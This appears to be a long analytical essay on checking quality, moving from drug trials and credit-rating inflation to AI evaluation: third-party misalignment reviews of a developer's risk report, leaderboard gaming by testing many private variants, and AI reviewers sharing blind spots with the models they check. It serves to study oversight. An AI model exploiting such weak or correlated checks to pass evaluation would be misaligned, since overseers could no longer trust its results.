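A surrogate endpoint is useful only if it predicts what patients care about. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* finds that only a third of trials in those cancers used survival as their main measure. Many of the others measured how long patients went before their tumors grew, which often does not predict how long they live. So a company can win quick approval for a drug that shrinks tumors without extending lives.

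Surrogates may also explain an apparent counterexample to Budish and colleagues. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* points out that companies sponsor many trials in breast cancer, which patients often survive for years. But only 12% of the breast cancer trials in the other study used survival as their main measure, so most of the companies didn't have to wait that long. Breast cancer is also common, which makes it a large market.

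Heart disease had better surrogates. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, found that high blood pressure and high cholesterol greatly raise the risk of heart disease. After further trials supported the link, companies could test drugs by their effect on those measures without waiting for heart attacks. No single company had much reason to pay for the original study, because its rivals would have gained as much from it.

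AI developers have even less time than drug companies to benefit from test results, since a rival may overtake a model within months. A ten-year test of the model's forecasts would finish too late to affect its sales, but a user may keep relying on a forecast long after the developer has withdrawn the model.

Developers can use surrogates too, such as scoring a model on events a few weeks away or checking whether its answers are consistent. No equivalent of the Framingham study has shown, over decades of outcomes, that models that do well on these measures also give better ten-year advice. Without that evidence, a high score on short forecasts may predict accuracy on long ones no better than a smaller tumor predicts survival.

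### When hospitals can't see quality

A trial shows that a properly made drug works, but not that a particular vial is uncontaminated. Similarly, evaluating an AI model does not show whether a particular output is correct.

Policy & Medicine's *FDA Drug Shortages* summarizes a 2013 paper on generic injectable drugs by Janet Woodcock and Marta Wosińska, who then worked at the FDA. Hospitals buy these drugs mainly on price because they assume anything on the market is good enough. They can't see whether a factory maintains its equipment. If a contaminated injection causes an infection, doctors will probably blame the illness, since many of these patients have weak immune systems. Doctors did notice problems with the anesthetic propofol, partly because many people who receive it are fairly healthy.

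Factories had found glass, metal, bacteria and mold in products that should have been sterile, and some had to stop production. In 2011, 251 essential drugs ran short, nearly three-quarters of them injectable. Quality failures at factories directly caused 56% of the injectable shortages.

Hospitals couldn't easily switch suppliers, because seven firms made almost all of these drugs. After one factory closed in early 2010, the number of chemotherapy drugs in short supply rose from 4 to 24. Only 11 of 900 applications (about 1%) to sell a generic injectable between 2000 and 2011 named a second factory, compared with almost 20% of applications for branded ones. Some contracts penalized a manufacturer that failed to deliver, but the penalties had little effect because there was often no other source.

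Closing an unsafe factory can deprive patients of a drug they need, so the FDA sometimes lets production continue while the company makes repairs. This may have made manufacturers more careless, because a company that expects to stay open has less reason to invest in quality beforehand.

Some economists instead blame a 2005 change that reduced what Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays for these drugs. Shortages increased more among drugs that depended heavily on Medicare, but Woodcock and Wosińska saw similar trends among drugs that the change should not have affected. Both explanations may be partly right, since lower prices leave less money for maintenance that buyers can't see.

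Hospitals also have little to gain from paying more. Wosińska and Frank (2023), in *Federal policies to address persistent generic drug shortages*, note that patients bear part of the harm when a drug runs out. According to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers, Wosińska estimates that shortages cost the average hospital only about $60,000 a year. A hospital that paid $100,000 more for reliable suppliers would lose money even if it never had another shortage. Hospital pharmacists still counted 227 active shortages in the second quarter of 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Drug Shortages in the United States 2026* (2026).

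Researchers have had trouble measuring quality too. Ball (2025) told a US Senate committee that they first have to work out where a company made each drug. Ball and colleagues did this for 2,443 generics. ScienceAlert reports that they found drugs made in India were associated with 54% more serious harms, such as hospitalization and death, than those made in the United States. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain part of the gap.

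A large buyer can arrange its own checks. Kaiser Permanente, a health system with millions of members, won't buy certain generics until an independent laboratory has certified them. Publishing quality scores for patients might help less, because patients rarely choose which company's injection they get. Brookings' *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026) warns that such transparency could backfire.

### AI tools in hospitals

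Buyers of medical AI can't see how good a tool is, and results come slowly. A hospital may need months to learn whether a tool's warnings helped patients, and a tool that works well in one hospital may do badly in another.

The FDA clears most AI devices because they resemble a device already on sale, which usually spares the maker a new clinical trial. In a 2025 paper in JAMA Network Open, Windecker and colleagues read the public summaries of 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study reported for 56% of the devices and an explicit statement that there was none for another 24%. Only 8% of the reported studies followed patients forward in time, and 2% assigned patients to groups at random. Some makers may have done studies that are missing from the summaries, and a tool that only sharpens an image may not need a trial.

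Lee and colleagues, in JAMA Health Forum the same year, looked at 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, so further testing might have caught many of these faults. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

Missing validation may not have caused the recalls, since so many devices lack it. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls. Pressure from investors might have led them to launch too early, but their products may also have more users to notice faults.

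Hospitals can test a tool on their own patients' records before relying on it. Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, including AI. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances and those that built their own models were more likely to check.

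One such check found that a model used in hospitals performed much worse than its seller had reported. Epic, which sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By the company's figures, the model would give a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't 76% to 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 63%, where guessing would give 50%. At the alert level they tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

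Smaller hospitals have fewer cases to learn from. At Michigan's rate of about 7%, a hospital with 2,000 stays a year would see about 140 cases of sepsis, enough for a rough test. For a tool that predicts an event occurring in one stay in a thousand, the same hospital would see about two cases a year and would need other hospitals' records to find out whether the tool works.

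## When the seller pays the checker: credit ratings and AI evaluation

Small hospitals would not each need to test an AI tool if they all trusted a specialist that had tested it. Bond investors have had such specialists for over a century. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade how likely the borrower is to repay it. AAA is the best grade. Bonds with high enough grades are called investment grade, and the rest are called speculative grade, or "junk".

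A credit rating saves thousands of investors from studying the same accounts. But in 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded tens of thousands of securities, including many it had rated AAA. All of the original ratings had been paid for, usually by the seller.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. Ratings are hard to keep from people who haven't paid, especially if subscribers can photocopy them. This may be why the agencies began to charge the issuer, the borrower that sells the bond. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, investors read the ratings for free.

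When issuers pay for their own credit ratings, they fund a check that perhaps no single investor would buy. However, Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that issuers want favorable ratings, which lower their interest costs, but not necessarily accurate ones. An agency that pleases its clients too often may lose investors' trust, and then its ratings are worth little to issuers too.

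But investors, like a lawyer's clients, can punish only the errors they notice. Defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so the chance that an inflated rating is exposed can be low. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) predicts that agencies will inflate ratings more during booms and when more investors take ratings at face value.

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011), Jiang, Stanford and Xie used the gap between these dates to test whether charging issuers raised ratings. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

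The average increase was about a fifth of a grade. It lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its grades only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid higher fees. Moody's was rating the same bonds, so a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the result.

S&P's higher ratings could still have been more accurate if its earlier ones were too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies' default predictions became more accurate and prompt, relative to those of investor-paid agencies, after they adopted issuer-pays. The fees may have let them do more work on each bond. Charging the seller can therefore both increase the amount of checking and bias the result.

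Charging investors doesn't remove the bias either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which a paying client's existing investments influenced people acting as raters. An investor who holds a bond doesn't want it downgraded. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinize the rating.

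### Shopping for the best rating

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model an issuer that asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the highest.

Suppose each agency is independently equally likely to rate a bond correctly, one grade too high or one grade too low. A single agency's ratings are right on average. But if an issuer asks two agencies and publishes the higher grade, that grade is too high five times in nine and too low one time in nine. On average it is 0.44 grades too high, or 0.67 if the issuer asks three agencies.

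Complex products make this worse because agencies disagree about them more. If their errors are two grades instead of one, average inflation doubles to 0.89 grades with two agencies and 1.33 with three. If a bond is so simple that all the agencies agree, the issuer gains nothing by shopping. Investors could correct for the inflation if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but an issuer has no reason to mention the ratings it rejected.

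More competition gives issuers more agencies to choose from and reduces the profits an agency can expect from a good reputation. Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition using the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in each.

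The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more of the market, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and predicted defaults less well. In industries where Fitch's share was low, a company that S&P rated as junk was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as one it rated investment grade. That ratio, which would be one if the ratings were useless for predicting default, was only 2.2 where Fitch's share was high.

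Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew as elsewhere, so borrowers there don't seem to have been harder to judge. Issuers also had little chance to avoid the older agencies, which rated over 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. The damage therefore probably came more from the weaker reward for a good reputation than from issuers shopping for ratings.

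Other researchers have challenged the finding. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reexamines Fitch's growth and finds no link between that growth and inflated ratings after accounting for other differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Competition among checkers doesn't guarantee better checks, though the evidence that it makes them worse is mixed.

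### AAA ratings for complex securities

In a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a seller pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses. If the top tranche makes up 70% of the pool, its investors lose nothing until the pool has lost 30% of its value. Investors accept low interest on tranches rated AAA, so the seller wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

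A 2009 draft of Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* explains how a bank assembling a CDO got it rated. The bank could use the agencies' software for free to see what rating a design would probably get, and change the design before requesting a rating. Selling the CDO often depended on getting a particular grade from a particular agency. If the bank and the agency couldn't agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

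The published study, by Griffin and Tang (2012), examines 916 CDOs and finds that a leading agency often approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. According to the draft, 84% of the adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1% of the pool to the AAA tranche. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the most help:

| CDOs, grouped by the AAA share the model supported | Model | Approved |
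|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | About 85% | 85.3% |

In the lowest fifth, the adjustment reduced the loss that a pool could suffer before AAA investors lost money from 57.4% to 30.6%.

Differences in managers' experience and in protections such as insurance, which an analyst might reasonably consider if the model leaves them out, did not explain these adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own standard for AAA, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. That would have reduced the value of the 916 CDOs by about $86 billion.

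The downgrades went far beyond CDOs. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of all kinds in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, compared with 885 in 2006 (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010, *The Credit Rating Crisis*). Nearly a third of the tranches downgraded in 2007 and 2008 had been rated AAA. Home loans backed 64% of the downgraded securities. Banks and insurers wrote off about $218 billion on CDOs made from other loan-backed securities, 42% of their crisis losses up to early 2009.

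Ratings shopping explains only part of this. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as expected if issuers had hidden the worse ratings. But over 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. They also blame statistical models that underestimated how many borrowers could default together. Banks built many CDOs to the same pattern, so one mistake in a model affected them all.

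Agencies may also have matched each other's leniency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that AAA tranches of CDOs were more likely to default when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had, the opposite of what shopping alone would produce. The two agencies often disagreed about the quality of the loans and how likely the loans were to default together, yet they usually approved AAA tranches of the same size. An agency was more likely to approve a larger AAA tranche than its own model supported when its rival's model was more lenient. An investor who saw two AAA ratings might have taken them for independent opinions, when one agency had adjusted its rating to keep the business.

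### What heavier penalties did

Before the crisis, agencies could usually defeat lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions, protected as free speech. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. It also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to punish agencies. If too little liability had caused careless ratings, ratings should have improved after the Act.

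Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 until the Act with those from the following two years. The ratings became harsher but less informative:

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a junk rating, other things equal | 1 | 1.19 |
| Odds of a "false warning", other things equal | 1 | 1.84 |
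| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

A false warning here is a junk rating on a bond that doesn't default within a year. This measure is crude, because most junk bonds don't default in any given year and a junk rating can be correct even if the borrower pays. The price changes are better evidence. After a downgrade, bond prices moved about a third less and stock prices half as much, which suggests that investors learned less from it.

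Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties in their longer paper. Investors may sue over a good rating if the borrower defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a bad rating if the borrower repays. An agency can therefore protect itself by lowering grades, without investigating more carefully. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch was weak and Moody's and S&P had the most business to lose. The recession might also have lowered ratings, but the results held after Dimitrov and colleagues allowed for economic conditions.

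They warn that their findings may not apply to securities like CDOs. Other researchers have found less uniform effects on corporate bonds. In *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022) conclude that the Act's effect depended on how complex the bond was.

Agencies can also respond to liability by withholding their ratings. Another part of the Act made them liable for errors in ratings that appeared in the official documents for a sale. The agencies refused to let issuers include the ratings, the market for loan-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities.

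An AI evaluator would have the same incentive if it were liable for passing dangerous models but not for failing safe ones. It could avoid all liability by failing every model, but buyers would then learn nothing from its verdicts.

### Who checks AI developers

METR, a nonprofit, tests the most capable AI models and reviews developers' claims about their safety. It works mainly on catastrophic risks, not everyday errors, but it discloses more than most evaluators about its terms with developers. METR relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it uses free model access and computing credits from them.

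Developers still decide what METR can see. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

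Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public version couldn't have reached.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But readers can't know how often developers use such vetoes. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and developers block two of the critical ones. Readers see two critical reviews out of eight, or 25%, when the true share is 40%. Unpublished credit ratings create the same problem, which can arise even when no one pays the evaluator.

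That month, Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still remove confidential information. METR used its greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

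| | Review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Assessment of research speed, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or remove any part | Remove non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

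METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it made the cuts because the information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind them, so they have to rely on METR's judgment, much as investors rely on a rating agency's.

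In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the commentator Brinsa compares Anthropic's public report in August with the private version that METR could read. The public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave different impressions.

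METR has criticized Anthropic's risk assessments in ways one would not expect from an evaluator trying to please its host. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that an earlier model posed very little risk of automating research dangerously, but judged the evidence inadequate. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

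Even so, access can influence an evaluator the way fees influence a rating agency. METR can't repeat this work without Anthropic's permission, no matter who pays its staff. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody threatens it.

Developers can also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says the company is talking to others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture also earns money by helping clients use Claude, so its independence depends partly on how much that business matters to it.

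A developer has less room to shop for a favorable evaluator when one evaluator examines several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But participation was voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could have declined.

Some checks of AI have been closer to issuer-pays. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score of about 25% for its o3 model, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model and problem set,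 so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was wrong, but Epoch AI's test shows that a checker can take a seller's money and still publish a disappointing result.

### Leaderboards and certificates

Public leaderboards let buyers compare models for free. On one of the best known, Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Most votes are therefore plausibility checks, which reward answers that read well.

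Developers could also test several versions of a model there in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of them is like shopping for a credit rating. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical random error of 10 points in their scores, the highest score would be about 20 points too high by luck alone. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that every developer was free to submit more models.

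When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for a version tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different and ranked 32nd once the operators added it. The discrepancy soon became public because anyone could test the downloadable model, an advantage AI buyers have over investors in CDOs.

The leaderboard began as a university project, but its operators formed a company in 2025 and now sell evaluations to AI developers, among others. The company therefore earns money from some of the firms it ranks. Like a rating agency, it also needs the public to trust its rankings.

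Private certificates are closer still to credit ratings, since the seller usually hires the certifier. For certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, an auditor checks whether a company has suitable procedures for managing its AI, such as assigning responsibility for risks. Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025. The certificate doesn't cover how often a model's answers are wrong, so it doesn't show buyers that the model is accurate.

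The insurance start-up AIUC has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which requires outside auditors and regular technical tests. AIUC also arranges insurance for products that pass. If the insurers have to pay when a certified product fails, they have a reason to insist on strict tests. Rating agencies lacked that incentive because they didn't own the bonds they rated.

There is little public evidence on whether certified AI products fail less often, but an older certificate for websites did badly. TRUSTe charged websites for a seal vouching for their privacy practices, and the economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dishonest sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards didn't keep them out. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of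 the annual checks it had promised, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some AI evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, don't depend on the seller's money. The British government pays for the Institute, which tests models before release. A developer can't get a better verdict from either evaluator by threatening to take its fees elsewhere, though it can still refuse access.

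An investor could buy a CDO on the strength of a three-letter rating, while METR's reviews run to many pages of reasons and doubts. That detail makes the reviews harder to inflate but also harder for an ordinary buyer to use. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has pointed out that good evaluation also depends on the evaluator's expertise and on tests that others can repeat. Outsiders can't repeat a test that relies on a developer's private data.

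The biggest difference is in the law. Banks' and insurers' capital requirements depended on credit ratings, and many pension funds could hold only investment-grade securities. Issuers and these investors therefore needed good ratings to do business with each other, even if neither learned much from them. No law yet requires developers to get a favorable verdict from an outside evaluator before selling a general-purpose AI model. New York City does require employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, but it sets no passing score.

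Without such a requirement, an AI developer has less reason to shop for a lenient evaluator, but it can sell its model without any outside check. A law could require models to pass an outside evaluation before they are sold, but if developers chose and paid their evaluators, the law would recreate the conditions in which banks obtained AAA ratings for CDOs. Someone else could choose the evaluators instead, as a regulator did in an Indian experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random.

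## Whether AI can check AI

The main reason to expect the shortfall in checking to shrink is that AI makes checks cheaper too. In the earlier example, cutting the price of each check by 90% removed 90% of the avoidable cost. How much this helps in practice depends on whether the cost of checking falls faster than the cost of producing, and on whether one model detects another's mistakes.

### The race between writing and reading

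In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention for checking research papers. When AI makes papers easier to write, authors write more of them, and more papers compete for that attention. Readers then give up more in other checks each time they check a paper, even if the check takes no longer than before. As a result, they check a narrower range of authors.

AI can also reduce the attention each check takes. Kuhle proves that readers check a wider range of authors only if the attention per check falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. If AI halves both, readers check twice as many papers, but authors write twice as many, so the share they check stays the same.

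In Kuhle's numerical illustration, using a wrong paper does twice as much damage as using a correct one is worth. The cost of writing falls steadily along two paths. On the first, a check always takes the same attention. On the second, the attention falls twice as fast as the cost of writing, so when writing costs half as much, a check takes a quarter of the attention. Kuhle's formulas give these results:

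| Cost of writing | Authors checked on the first path, by their chance of being right | Papers checked, first path | Papers checked, second path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 35% to 82% | 52% | 52% |
| Half | 51% to 74% | 27% | 100% |
| One-tenth | 64% to 68% | 6% | 100% |

The illustration assumes that a check finds every error. If AI makes checks faster but also makes them miss more errors, readers gain less than the second path shows.

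### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a second model that checks them misses 10% of errors in general. If the second model misses the first one's errors at that same rate, only 0.5% of the answers are wrong and pass the check.

But suppose half of the first model's errors come from a blind spot that both models share, such as an outdated tax rule in their training text. The checker misses all of those errors and a tenth of the others, so 2.75% of all answers are wrong but still pass. If the shared blind spot causes every error, all 5% get through.

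Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false statements that two models both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 5% of false statements and the other 10%, then 0.5% pass both when the models' errors are unrelated. That share rises to 2.1% when the correlation is 0.25, which is about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers.

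The tests covered 15 models that anyone can download, most of them weaker than the best commercial ones. On average, two models agreed that 13% of the false statements were true. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false.

Checking for contradictions exposes some of these shared errors. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", a user can tell that it is wrong about one of them without knowing any arithmetic. But a model that accepts only the false statement is consistent, so this check doesn't catch the error.

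Using a checker from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so checks by a second model may become less independent as models improve.

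Adding more checkers has the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent opinions that n such judges are worth is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

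Some of those errors may be defensible, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the questions. Math problems have clearer answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 math problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

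The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 such problems. Shared failures are most dangerous when the models give the same wrong answer, but here they may have given different ones, and a user who compared them would at least notice the disagreement.

### Summaries and false confidence

A reader with no time to check papers can ask an AI to summarize what most of them conclude. Kuhle models a large literature on a yes-or-no question, in which careful authors make independent errors and a share of the papers simply repeats one AI's answer. When the AI is wrong, the summary repeats its mistake if that share exceeds:

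1 − 1/(2q)

where q is the chance that a careful paper is right. If q is 80%, the threshold is 37.5%. Below it, the careful papers outvote the AI. Above it, the summary is only as reliable as the AI, and everyone who relies on it makes the same mistakes.

The threshold is lower if an AI also decides which papers to publish and favors those that agree with it. If it accepts only half of the papers that disagree, the threshold falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the summary repeats the AI's mistakes even when no author has used AI, because the AI has rejected too many papers that could correct those mistakes. Kuhle suggests that summaries should also draw on papers that nobody has reviewed. This restores the 37.5% threshold but can't raise it further.

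Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. AI checking lets a firm record more of its work as verified for less money, so the firm hands more tasks to AI. If the AI doing the work and the AI checking it fail in the same ways, the recorded share of verified work can hold steady while the quality of that work falls. This is a prediction from their model, not a measurement.

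Some British business leaders already use one AI to fact-check another, according to a survey by the research company GWI reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). Of the leaders surveyed, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. That figure doesn't show whether a second AI had approved the insight.

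### What AI code reviewers catch

AI review of AI-written code is now common beyond the company where AI tools came to review 84% of changes. In the projects covered by *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), only AI reviewed 58% of the AI-written changes that received a review, and only people reviewed 8%. People may have read some of the 58% without leaving a comment.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how many real bugs such reviewers find. They collected 1,000 past changes to public software, each containing a bug that a person later confirmed, and had AI reviewers examine the original changes. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, at $2.97 per review. With a model released about five months earlier, the rate was 47.7%.

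AI reviewers did much worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs were impossible to see without knowing the rest of the system. They spent most of their time reading, and the best model ran code in only about 10% of its steps, so much of its review only checked whether the code looked plausible. Some reviewers believed a misleading comment in the code or a misleading description of the change, though these could fool a human reviewer too.

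Security flaws produced similar results. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 changes that had introduced flaws into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The price of a review was a poor guide to how much it caught:

| Model | Flaws found | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 |
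| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 |

All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance of even one flaw escaping all eight would have been only about 5%. The models could have missed the same flaws just because some are harder to find, but a firm that hired all eight as reviewers would be equally exposed to those flaws whatever the cause.

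In 68% of the misses, the model raised a concern about a file that contained the flaw but misdiagnosed the problem. A programmer who followed up might still have found the flaw, or might have fixed the wrong thing. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models under test, judged which diagnoses were right. Its verdicts matched those of another Anthropic model 97% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy if the two tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers also checked 50 verdicts by hand and agreed with Opus 5.5 on 46, half of them cases where the two models had disagreed.

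### The cost of false alarms

Neither study measured how often the reviewers raised false alarms, which can cost more than the reviews. Suppose a firm pays $3 each for AI reviews of 1,000 changes, or $3,000 in total. The reviewer flags 36 of the 50 changes that contain a bug, but also wrongly flags 95 sound ones. If a programmer earning $75 an hour spends 20 minutes on each of the 131 flagged changes, that adds $3,275. Halving the price of the AI reviews would reduce the total by less than a quarter, because the programmer's time makes up more than half of it.

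The closest thing to a measured rate comes from *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), in which AI judges assessed whether each code review comment was useful. Google's Gemini Code Assist did well on this measure, with 78% of its comments rated useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs. A reviewer can avoid false alarms by making few comments. The best systems in the study, which used older models such as GPT-5.2, found about a third of the bugs.

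Results from working projects are less encouraging than the best test scores. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 projects. Reviews involving AI agents often reached a decision faster, but their quality was no better. Projects chose when to use AI, so differences between the changes may explain part of this. Yang, He and colleagues also cite a study of 4,335 changes at companies. Developers in that study acted on many AI comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and changes took longer to complete.

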